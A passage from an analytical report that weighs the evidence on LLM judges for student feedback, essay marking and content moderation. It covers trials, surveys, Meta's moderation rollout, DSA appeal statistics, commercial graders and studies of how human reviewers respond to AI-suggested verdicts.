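The economics trial compared AI-assisted feedback with ordinary feedback from people who had read the essays, which is closer to the choice a university faces. Essays improved by 23 percentage points between drafts with AI-assisted comments and by 17 points with ordinary comments. After adjusting for differences between students, assistants and first drafts, Lu and colleagues estimated the advantage at 5 points, or about two more rubric items.

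The published effect size for this 5-point gain is a d of 0.50, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. That probably overstates the practical gain. The final drafts' scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so 5 points is 0.29 standard deviations, which would move a student only to about the 62nd percentile. The published figure probably uses the smaller variation that remained after the adjustments.

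A bigger concern is that an LLM scored the essays using the same method that had produced the suggestions. If the LLM misread a rubric item, its comment could lead a student to make an unnecessary change, and the scorer could then reward that change. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 85% of the scorer's judgements. That leaves about five disagreements per essay, while the AI-assisted group's advantage was two items. Random errors would largely cancel out over hundreds of essays, but errors that favour the AI-assisted group would not. The researchers had good reasons not to rely on the assistants' own marks, which varied a lot between assistants. If people scored a sample of final drafts from both groups without knowing which group each came from, the results would show how much of the gain is real.

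The trial had no group that received the LLM's comments directly, so it cannot show how much the assistants contributed. The suggestions did not save the assistants any time; the benefit in the economics course was more feedback for the same amount of work. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (2026), Copeland, a quality assurance manager at a business school, explains why universities hope to save time. A marker who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words on each gets through 85,000 words, about the length of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

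### Whether the gains last

A student can write a better revision without learning anything. For example, they might add a missing sentence about substitute goods in response to a comment, then forget the idea a week later.

Lu and colleagues tested this by asking the students questions on the same economics after they had submitted their revisions. People marked the answers without knowing which feedback each student had received, so the result does not depend on an LLM's scores. The adjusted estimate was 0.7 percentage points lower for students with AI-assisted feedback, a difference well within what chance would produce.

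Their analysis compared students whose revisions were equally good, so it could miss any learning that came from writing a better revision. This makes little difference here, because in the same analysis a revision that scored 5 points higher went with a test score only about 0.45 points higher. The researchers suggest that students had too little practice, since each idea usually came up only once in an essay.

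The test cannot measure longer-term effects, and neither can the rest of the course, because the groups swapped and every student eventually received both kinds of feedback. In the trial by Meyer and colleagues, students went on to write about a different topic, but the gain of 0.19 was in their revisions of the first essay. The best test of a lasting benefit would be to have students write something new, without help, weeks after they last used the tool. Until more trials do this, there is much stronger evidence that the feedback improves students' drafts than that it makes them better writers.

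Another study suggests that students can overestimate what they have learned. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) describes an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Students with both AI support and feedback from lecturers did best, while those with AI support but no feedback did worst and were the most confident. The AI was helping them make diagnoses, not commenting on their work, so this is a better argument against leaving students alone with AI than against AI feedback. The account gives no sample size or scores.

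Records of ordinary use are even harder to interpret. HEPI's *Ethical AI in higher education* reports that students who used Studiosity's AI feedback tool were more likely to continue their studies. Students who seek feedback on their drafts are probably more committed to begin with, so the tool may have had no effect on whether they stayed.

### What surveys of students show

Henderson and colleagues surveyed students at four Australian universities who used generative AI for their studies. According to Student Voice's *Students use Generative AI for feedback, but trust teachers more*, of the 6,960 who said whether they had asked AI for feedback, 49.7% had. Among the 3,328 who compared it with feedback from their teachers, 60.1% rated the AI's feedback as trustworthy, and 90.5% rated their teachers' that way.

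Buckingham Shum and Girdler (2025), in *GenAI vs teachers*, report that the students surveyed valued getting AI feedback at any time, and found it easier to understand and less negative in tone. Some felt that asking an AI was less personally risky than asking a teacher. But students thought teachers were better at identifying what needed to change. Buckingham Shum notes that few of the students had probably used an AI tool built around their own course materials. Such tools are now more common and could change students' opinions.

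*AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), an article on the British higher education news site Wonkhe, describes students as "vehemently opposed" when surveyed on whether academics should use AI to mark. Its author, Jim Dickinson, has little faith in such survey questions because they leave out what kind of marking is involved and whether a person will take part. Stephenson and Armstrong's large British survey found that 94% of 1,054 undergraduates had used AI to help with assessed work, but it did not cover staff using AI to mark that work.

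The experiment in *AI-assisted marking in higher education* deals with Dickinson's objection by having 340 students choose repeatedly between detailed descriptions of marking arrangements. These differed in five ways, including who did the marking, how quickly the marks came back, and whether there was evidence that the marks were reliable. Who did the marking mattered most. Students consistently preferred a combination of human and AI marking, and strongly rejected AI alone. Evidence of reliability also had a large effect, while faster marking mattered less. Students were choosing between descriptions, so the result shows what they would accept in principle, not how they would react to a disappointing mark.

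The mark students receive can change their view of AI grading. *Fairness perceptions of AI in grading systems* (Jones-Jang, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a South Korean experiment with 228 students, found that they generally considered human professors fairer than AI graders. Copeland cites the experiment as evidence that students distrust AI grading, but students who were dissatisfied with the current system were more open to AI, especially if they received a low grade. Those with high grades preferred professors whether they were dissatisfied or not. Students' views of AI grading may therefore depend partly on who they think will give them a better mark, rather than on principle alone.

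People seem more comfortable with AI feedback on drafts than with AI marking. *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*, in Times Higher Education, reports a YouGov survey in which 78% of students thought it acceptable to use AI to suggest improvements to work they had already written. In another YouGov poll, reported by Tes, 62% of 2,221 adults opposed teachers using AI to mark coursework and 27% supported it. The polls covered different groups and questions, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction makes sense because much more depends on a mark than on draft feedback.

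### What the focus groups add

OpRaise held nine focus groups of about an hour each, with 14 staff and 11 students. The discussions help explain why someone might object to AI marking even if the marks were accurate. Participants described assessment as part of a "social contract", in which students make an effort and someone who knows the subject takes their work seriously. A Manchester Met student thought harsh feedback from an AI might make students feel that nobody important had received their hard work. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. A Cambridge student said talking to a lecturer about an essay was almost an inspiration to try harder.

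Some staff suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs rather than improve teaching, and the researchers concluded that AI had magnified existing distrust. They also argue that marking shows staff how students think, and that teaching and course design depend on this. A lecturer who receives 50 finished comments instead of reading the 50 essays may not find out what the class has misunderstood.

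A sample of 25 people is too small to show how common these views are. If 5 of the 11 students had held an opinion, the 95% confidence interval for all students would run from about 17% to 77%, even if the 11 were a random sample. They were not, and all the participants came from psychology at three universities. People in a group also influence each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same answers given separately. The participants' difficulty in telling AI feedback from human feedback is subject to the same limits. A proper test would give many readers a larger set of comments and count the correct guesses.

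The participants were also discussing something that most universities have not yet introduced. In a 2026 study by Rose and colleagues, students said AI feedback lacked a "personal touch". Student Voice's *Students find AI feedback useful but not personal enough to trust* (2026) points out that these students were also discussing possible uses of AI, not comparing real comments. Still, better accuracy would not remove the concern about personal contact. Students lose something if AI feedback replaces a conversation with a lecturer, but a student who would otherwise get no comments on a draft has much less to lose.

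### A wrong comment and a wrong mark

An error in feedback on a draft usually does less harm than an error in a final mark, because there is still time to correct it and it affects only part of the work. If an LLM makes ten comments on a draft and one is wrong, a student who follows the wrong one may lose only a mark or two, and the other nine may still improve the essay. If an LLM gives a final essay 58 when it deserves 62, the student gets a lower second for that piece of work instead of an upper second.

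This protection depends on the student noticing the error, and the students who most need feedback are often the least able to do so. A student who confuses demand with quantity demanded, for example, may learn the mistake from a wrong comment that someone who understands the difference could dismiss. Lu and colleagues cite research in which errors in AI feedback reduced what students learned. If the error comes from the rubric or the prompt, it may also reach everyone on the course, so students may not discover it by comparing their comments.

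False reassurance can do more damage than a wrong correction, because it gives the student no reason to check. The models in the OpRaise study gave essays worth less than 50 almost 12 marks too many on average. A student whose draft deserves 45 might be told it is worth 57 and stop working on it. A university that uses LLMs for feedback could reduce this risk by asking for comments without a provisional mark.

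If the same LLM comments on drafts and marks the final work, the difference between the two also shrinks. A student who follows its bad advice may get a higher mark as a result, and will then have good reason to follow it again in the next essay.

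## What has been observed where LLM judges are in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests in which researchers chose the material. When a company uses an LLM judge on real posts or essays, outsiders must rely on the company's own figures, accounts from its staff, and the decisions that users challenge. Meta's change of system in 2026 is the largest case in moderation. In education, No More Marking, a UK company whose LLM judges compare pupils' writing in pairs, has published results from its first year.

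### Meta's rollout

Meta's moderation was largely automatic before LLMs took on much of it. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that automated tools made 19.3 million of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts and comments in the EU from January to June 2025, or 81%. The tools included limits on how fast an account can post, software that matches copies of known violations, and AI models trained on reviewers' past decisions. People reviewed some of the posts that users reported or the tools selected, and LLM judges are now replacing part of this human work.

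In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described a test in which LLMs detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than the company's existing automation and human reviewers. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that the new tools are built on LLMs. The announcement included these early results:

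| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as many violations caught as by review teams, with a rate of mistakes more than 60% lower |
| Scams that steal login details | 5,000 attempts a day stopped that no review team had caught |
| Impersonation of celebrities | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities |
| Scam adverts and other serious violations | 7% fewer views |

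Only the first result compares the system with people on both false positives and misses. The figure of 5,000 scam attempts is hard to interpret without the total number of attempts and the number of innocent messages the system blocked. Some of the work also differs from judging a post against a rule. In one of Meta's examples, the system identified a stolen account from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile.

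According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys a system only after it consistently does better than current methods. Under this relative standard, a model that is wrong 18% of the time could replace a process that is wrong 20% of the time. Meta also requires each model to meet accuracy benchmarks, but gives no figures for them.

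In June, the Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Accounts of the article differ on when Meta reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places it in 2025. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) says only that it has "already" happened, and Social Media Today (2026) says that AI tools manage half of these tasks "now".

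The first half of 2026 seems more likely. In December 2025 Meta was still describing tests and a transition over several years, and it later said it had begun experimenting with the more advanced systems in 2026. An earlier date isn't impossible, because Meta had announced in January 2025 that LLMs would give second opinions on some content.

LLMs that handle half of human review requests are handling much less than half of all moderation. If people still made 19% of removals, as on Facebook in the EU in early 2025, LLMs that took over half their work would make roughly 10% of removals. That figure probably understates the effect on users, since the posts that reach a person tend to be harder to judge than spam or copies of known violations. The plan for 90% also covers only certain types of content. Social Media Today omits this limit when it predicts that AI will soon make virtually all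 decisions.

Staff numbers are consistent with the reported shift. According to Social Media Today, Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell 23%, from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in its report on the first half of 2026.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

Meta's main evidence for the change comes from its own tests. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said that in its latest tests the new systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations. If both figures are right, the models wrongly remove fewer posts and also miss fewer violations than the people they replace. A judge that was only stricter would find more violations but also remove more permitted posts.

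How much better the model is depends on how well the reviewers do. If reviewers wrongly remove 10 of every 100 posts they take down, a model with 13% fewer mistakes wrongly removes about 9. If they wrongly remove 30, the model wrongly removes about 26. Likewise, finding 10% more violations could mean catching 55 in every 100 instead of 50, or 99 instead of 90.

"Fewer mistakes" could also mean either fewer wrong removals or a smaller share of removals that are wrong. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly, and the models find 10% more violations, which makes 990 correct removals. If the number of wrong removals falls by 13%, the models make 87 instead of 100. If the share of removals that are wrong falls by 13%, from 10% to 8.7%, they make about 94.

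An overall drop in mistakes can hide an increase in some languages. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes on English posts and 100 on posts in other languages, and the models make 70 and 104. The total falls by 13%, from 200 to 174, although the models are worse outside English. Meta's new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this doesn't show how accurate they are in each language.

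The statement also gives no sample size. If people made 1,000 removals with a 10% error rate and models made 1,000 with an 8.7% error rate, the difference would be about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. With 10,000 removals each, it would be about three standard errors. Meta has enough posts to run a large test, but the choice of posts also matters. A sample dominated by one type of violation would reveal little about the others. The result for sexual solicitation, with over 60% fewer mistakes, was evidently far better than average.

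It is also unclear which people the models beat and who decided the right answers. Meta's most experienced reviewers may have supplied the reference verdicts, in which case the "humans" in the comparison were probably ordinary reviewers. According to The Decoder, Meta trained the models on past human decisions, so the models may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes. If the people who set the reference verdicts make the same mistakes, the models' errors will count as correct answers.

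The results may not apply to the model now in use. According to The Decoder and heise, Meta has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges found large shifts in grading severity even between versions of one company's model, so Meta would need to repeat its tests after switching to another developer's model.

### What Meta's staff describe

The insiders quoted in June said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. According to heise, they also considered the company's performance measures inadequate, a criticism Meta rejects. In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and that it had become harder for users to get wrongful removals reversed. Harrison Dupré reports that some teams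 had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and that one employee who tried to contact certain teams found they no longer existed.

Accounts from a handful of anonymous employees can't establish an error rate, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs have reason to dislike the new system. But they see individual cases that outsiders don't, and their complaints are compatible with Meta's figures. The models could make fewer mistakes on average while doing badly in some languages. Users could also have fewer posts wrongly removed but find it harder to reach anyone who can restore them.

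*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both could be true if many appeals end before a person sees them.

### Meta's own measure of wrongful removals

Since late 2025, Meta has published its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025 it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% for Facebook and about 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong therefore fell from roughly one in eight to one in twelve, while Facebook's share barely changed.

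These figures are evidence against a general collapse in accuracy during the rollout. They are much weaker evidence about LLM judges in particular, because they combine every automated tool with human decisions. A serious problem under one rule could also barely change them. Hateful conduct made up about 4% of Facebook's removals in the EU in early 2025. If precision on those posts fell from 90% to 70%, the overall figure would drop by 0.8 percentage points.

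Meta also points out that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. That percentage is low mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of content in total, so it would stay below 1% even if every removal were a mistake. With hundreds of billions of posts each quarter, 0.1% could still be hundreds of millions.

Automated errors can also rise suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. Meta does not identify the faulty tool, so the bug may not have involved an LLM. Even so, a fault in a shared system can affect every post it checks, whereas a reviewer who misreads a rule affects only the posts that reviewer sees.

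Evidence about missed violations is also mixed. Meta credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook (the estimated share of content views that go to such posts) from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta said in March that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so some of the fall could come from the change in measurement. If similar models both remove posts and estimate how many violations remain, the figures will omit any type of nudity that neither detects.

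### Appeals and reversals

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions and requires large platforms to publish the results. In its first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% covers only appealed decisions, so it is not an error rate for all moderation decisions.

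Facebook's figures for January to June 2025 show why. They predate the 2026 rollout, so they provide only a baseline for evaluating LLM judges.

| Reason for removal | Removals | Appeals | Restored after appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,000 | 41,000 | 39,000 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity | 2,884,000 | 396,000 | 218,000 | 55% | 7.6% |
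| Spam | 10,944,000 | 389,000 | 106,000 | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,356,000 | 312,000 | 54,000 | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 197,000 | 23,000 | 12% | 2.5% |
| All reasons | 23,800,000 | 2,254,000 | 786,000 | 35% | 3.3% |

Appeals succeeded 94% of the time for cybersecurity and 12% for hateful conduct, yet Facebook restored the same share of removals in both. The difference is in who appealed. Users challenged 21% of removals for hateful conduct and fewer than 3% of those for cybersecurity. (The shares are approximate, because some appeals concern posts that Facebook removed before January.)

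Neither percentage measures the error rate. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 40% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the rest, which makes 400 justified appeals and 450 unjustified ones. The platform restores 320 posts from the first group and, by mistake, 18 from the second. The reversal rate is 338 out of 850, or 40%, and the platform has restored 3.4% of everything it removed, but the true error rate is 10%. This invented example is close to Facebook's totals, and a true error rate of about 10% would also fit Meta's estimate of its precision.

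Many users whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal, perhaps because they don't know how or don't expect to win. People who use a platform for their business have more reason to try. Meta also cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". A platform can restore a post on appeal for reasons other than an error, and it can reject a justified appeal.

Reversal rates are also hard to compare between languages. Meta reports that it later reversed 5.9% of automated removals of Facebook posts in Slovenian, 10.7% in English, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese, with Slovenian the lowest and Maltese the highest of all the languages reported. Automation may have made more mistakes in Italian than in English, but Italian speakers may also have appealed more often.

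Meta's overall figure for this measure is 4.1%, lower than the rate in any of the 24 languages. It covers both Facebook and Instagram and probably includes accounts as well as posts. Facebook alone terminated 109 million accounts in the EU in those six months and restored fewer than 1% of them after appeals, so including them would pull the average down. The 4.1% figure would therefore be a poor guide to how often Facebook wrongly removes posts in Italian.

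Reversal rates will be even harder to interpret if LLMs handle appeals. A model that reviews its own verdict, or another model's, may repeat the original mistake. Reversals would then fall without any improvement in accuracy. A rise could mean either more errors or a better appeals process.

### Independent reviews of disputed decisions

An outside body has less reason to defend the platform's decision. At Appeals Centre Europe, an independent organisation certified under the DSA, staff review disputed content from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms and decide whether the platform followed its own rules. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes handled between April 2025 and March 2026. Staff disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which they could see the content.

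Most of these cases concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them. The centre disagreed with 63% of those decisions and with 52% of decisions to remove a post. About half of all reviewed cases involved posts reported as hate speech that the platform had left up, so the overall figure depends heavily on one type of dispute. The centre reviewed fewer than 600 removals, while Facebook alone removed almost 24 million posts in the EU in six months. People who take a dispute this far are probably more convinced than most that the platform was wrong, and the platform's rules may be unusually hard to apply to their posts.

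In another 7,378 cases, or 72% of its decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Including them would give an "overturn rate" of 88%, but in these cases the centre did not judge whether the platform was right.

The missing content matters most for banned accounts. Users sent the centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, and platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. The centre overturned about a third of the suspensions for which it received content. The news site MyJoyOnline reports that Meta supplied relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. If platforms mostly share cases where their evidence is strong, the true share of wrongful bans among these disputes is higher than a third, but this can't be checked from the shared cases alone. The centre does not record whether an LLM, an older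 tool or a person made each original decision, so its results cannot show which of them errs most.

### A year of pairwise marking

No More Marking uses comparative judgement, in which judges compare pieces of writing in pairs and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each piece. The company assessed nearly 3 million pieces with human judges from 2017 until it added LLMs. Its *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that it has since assessed more than 200,000 with a combined system of human and LLM judges, which is now standard in its national projects.

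In an early trial, the AI agreed with 81% of teachers' 3,640 choices. On a similar earlier assessment, teachers had agreed with each other 87% of the time, according to No More Marking. In April 2026, after the AI had been in use for a year, *The black box of AI assessment* put agreement between AI and humans at 82–83%, compared with about 85% between two humans. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who wrote it, are No More Marking's director of education and chief executive, respectively.

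The gap is small, but a very consistent judge should do better than match the human figure. In a simple model where each teacher independently picks the better piece with probability a, two teachers agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

This equals 85% when a is about 92%, so a judge that always picked the better piece would agree with a teacher about 92% of the time. If some pairs are harder to judge than others, the figure is lower, but never below 85%. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that AI judges agree with teachers 82–83% of the time and with each other more than humans do. This suggests that the AI judges share some preferences that teachers don't. Position bias could contribute if the company does not balance the order of the pieces.

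Agreement also depends on which pairs the judges see. If half the pairs are so uneven that everyone agrees, overall agreement of 85% means 70% agreement on the other half, and 82.5% means 65%. The company's figures therefore can't be compared directly with results on other sets of essays.

Christodoulou and Wheadon offer two further checks on validity. When they split schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results correlated about equally well from one session to the next under both kinds of judge. AI scores for Australian pupils in Years 2 to 6 also showed the expected pattern of rapid early progress that then slows. Failing either check would be worrying, but a judge could pass both without judging quality well. Older children tend to write more, and a child who writes a lot in one session probably does so in the next, so a judge that mostly rewarded length might produce similar results.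 Christodoulou and Wheadon themselves use a hypothetical judge that measures only length as an example of a reliable system with no validity.

In *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, No More Marking attributes all of the largest disagreements between AI and teachers, in nearly 200,000 pieces of writing, to human error. For example, teachers had pressed the wrong button or been misled by bad handwriting. In some smaller disagreements, the AI seemed to be wrong. This is useful evidence that human verdicts are a flawed reference, though it comes from people who sell the system and presumably knew which verdict was the AI's. Looking at disagreements also can't uncover a fault that teachers and AI share.

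Teachers still make 10% of the choices and see every piece twice, which is possible if each piece appears in about 20 comparisons. The company can keep measuring how well the model agrees with teachers after the model changes, which a school that stopped human marking altogether could not do. But two comparisons are too few to give a reliable human score for one child, so the check works better for a whole assessment than for an individual result.

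Christodoulou could not get an undeserved top mark from the AI judges, but the company has not yet run the systematic attacks it plans. It also plans to compare the scores with reading and mathematics tests, and to find out whether teachers change what they teach once they know that an AI is judging. The AI still struggles with unusual responses outside its training data.

### Machine scoring in Texas and Massachusetts

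Texas introduced an automated scoring engine for written answers in its state tests, known as STAAR, in the 2023–24 school year. The engine is often cited in debates about AI marking, but it is not a clear case of an LLM judge. Like older essay scorers, it was trained on answers that people had already marked, and the Texas Education Agency distinguished it from chatbots such as ChatGPT.

In Massachusetts, an automated system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in the 2025 state tests. The problem was discovered after a teacher noticed scores that did not fit the pupils' writing. Public accounts called the system AI, but it may not have been an LLM. The figure of 1,400 counts essays affected by a particular fault, not essays on which a good examiner would have disagreed with the score, so it is not an error rate in the sense used for LLM judges.

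### Within one point

CoGrader, a commercial LLM grader, marks Texas pupils' practice answers for the state tests, and teachers then review the scores. According to the company's press release, *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (EdTech Chronicle, 2026), its scores were within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers and matched it exactly on 80.4%.

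Being within one point is easy on a short scale. If answers are scored 0, 1 or 2, a judge that gives every answer a 1 is within one point every time. If a judge guesses at random, and the official scores are spread evenly over a scale with K levels, the share within one point is

(3K − 2) / K²

| Scale | Exact match by guessing | Within one point by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0–2 | 33% | 78% |
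| 0–3 | 25% | 63% |
| 0–5 | 17% | 44% |
| 0–10 | 9% | 26% |

CoGrader was within one point on 99.7% of short answers and 96.0% of extended ones. The overall figure of 98.3% depends partly on the mix of questions, and implies that about 62% of the answers were short. Subtracting the exact matches leaves 17.9% of answers on which the grader was off by exactly one point, which is half the marks on a two-point question. The measure also doesn't show whether a judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient. A judge that scored every answer one point too low would still be within one point 100% of the time.

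The exact-match rate is more informative, and it compares well with the 63–75% CoGrader gives for two trained human raters. But the test answers came from the state's released scoring guides and rater-training materials, and the grader uses those scoring guides as examples when marking. Unless the company removed each test answer from the examples, the grader may have seen some of the official scores. Answers in such materials also usually illustrate a particular score, which would make them easier to classify than the ordinary answers on which human raters disagree. A fairer test would use new answers from ordinary classrooms, have two trained raters mark them blind, and report exact agreement, QWK and average error separately for each type of question.

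### What outsiders can check

Moderation has better public statistics than marking, largely because of the DSA. Anyone can look up how many posts Facebook removed under each rule in the EU, how many users appealed and how many posts it restored. The EU also keeps a public database of individual moderation decisions, with the grounds for each. But outsiders usually can't see the removed posts, so they can't tell whether a given decision was right. Even a certified appeals body gets the content in only a minority of cases.

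Individual decisions are easier to check in marking than in moderation, but overall data are scarcer. A pupil or teacher who has the essay, the rubric and the score can ask another examiner to mark it, which is how someone could spot the errors in Massachusetts. Researchers can do the same with volunteers' essays, as the OpRaise team did. But no equivalent of the DSA's appeal statistics covers the schools and companies that use LLM judges, and most of the published agreement figures come from the companies themselves.

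The most useful new evidence would differ by field. In content moderation, Meta could let independent reviewers label a random sample of its LLMs' decisions, including decisions to leave posts up, and publish how often the LLMs wrongly removed posts or wrongly left them up, by language and rule. In education, No More Marking could release a sample of anonymised pairs of writing with the human and AI choices for each, so that others could test whether length, handwriting or order explains why human and AI judges disagree.

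## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Schools and platforms often have a person check an LLM judge's verdicts, but this helps only if the person notices the errors. Experiments suggest that many reviewers correct only some of the errors they see, and that seeing a suggested verdict can change their decision. Reviewers also can't correct mistakes that never reach them, such as violations the judge did not flag.

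### Useful and uncritical reliance

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough scrutiny. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. A teacher who raises an LLM judge's suggested score from 50 to 56 when the essay deserves 65 has disagreed with the judge but may still be anchored.

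A high acceptance rate is not evidence of automation bias. In the economics trial by Lu and colleagues, teaching assistants kept 89% of the LLM's judgements. They reviewed well if the other 11% were the only wrong ones, but poorly if they missed many errors. To find out which, researchers have to show reviewers both correct and incorrect judgements and measure how often they overturn each kind.

Suppose a judge gives 100 yes-or-no verdicts, of which 90 are right:

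| Reviewer | Wrong verdicts overturned (of 10) | Correct verdicts overturned (of 90) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Overturns many | 7 | 9 | 88% |
| Overturns selectively | 7 | 2 | 95% |

The second reviewer catches most of the errors but still makes the results worse, so an experiment in which people see only wrong verdicts can't show whether their reviewing helps overall.

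### Teachers and wrong scores

The most direct evidence on marking comes from *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), which showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair score was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The rest saw one correct answer, so the fair score was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the suggested score came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked for their own score.

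| Suggested score | Average distance from fair score, "colleague" | Average distance from fair score, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for differences between teachers, the distance for harsh scores was 0.30 points (22%) larger under the AI label. For lenient scores, the difference between labels could easily be due to chance.

The label mattered less than the errors that remained under both labels. The suggested score was 3 points off. Teachers could easily work out the fair score from the list, but they removed only about half of the error when the suggestion was too harsh and 36% to 40% when it was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues conclude that the teachers anchored strongly on the suggestion. But no group marked without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error may have other causes, such as a wish to reward effort in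 weak work. The experiment also included no correct suggestions, so it doesn't show whether teachers would have wrongly changed those.

Teachers who rated the grader as more able tended to leave harsh scores further from the fair score, and the researchers suggest that harshness made the AI seem competent. But they collected these ratings only after the teachers had given their scores, and the news site Silicon Canals points out that a teacher who has just let a score stand has a reason to rate the grader well. The AI label had the clearest effect on younger teachers and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

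If the result holds for real marking, strong students could be marked unfairly low. LLM judges that bunch their marks in the middle are harshest on the best work, and teachers corrected harsh scores less when they were labelled as coming from an AI. However, the extra effect was only 0.3 points out of 10, and the task was much simpler than marking an essay.

*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, an experiment listed in the AEA RCT Registry, includes the comparison missing from the Greek study. In autumn 2025, schoolteachers graded several short pieces of work with no AI, with a suggested grade, or with a suggested grade and a short explanation. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much a suggestion changes marks, and comparing the last two shows whether an explanation helps.

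### Suggested labels and agreement between reviewers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, included people who saw no LLM suggestions. They recruited 410 online workers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination. Like moderation and marking, this task involves applying written definitions to text. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

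Among people who did not see GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels it had proposed. In the groups that saw the suggestions, the figure was 81–87%. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. The suggestions saved no time. People took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66–79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw the suggestions also felt more confident in their answers.

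The themes were open to interpretation, so some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. The study is therefore stronger evidence that suggestions influence people than that suggestions make them less accurate.

It also shows why closer agreement between reviewers can be misleading. All five people agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and with 38% when the suggested labels were highlighted. Teachers who were shown suggested marks might likewise give more similar marks, even if the suggestions were wrong.

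The same effect can make a judge look more accurate. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A platform that tests its judge against the decisions of moderators who saw the judge's verdicts could overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

### Moderators and explanations

Professional moderators may be harder to sway. In a 2024 study, *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts. For a third of the posts, the moderators saw only the text. For another third, they also saw the rule that the post supposedly broke. For the rest, coloured tags marked the relevant words, so that in "immigrants are parasites", "immigrants" would be tagged as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

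The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds. Showing the rule saved no time, and most moderators said in a survey afterwards that they looked at it only when in doubt.

Accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation, even on the posts that mattered most for detecting automation bias: the 10% that broke no rule but came with an explanation of why they did, and the 10% that broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation. The researchers took most of the explanations from a dataset labelled by people and altered some to imitate a model's mistakes. An LLM's fluent but wrong explanations might be more persuasive than these. The researchers also cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which wrong explanations seemed to change untrained workers' minds about whether posts were hateful.

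### What people and AI achieve together

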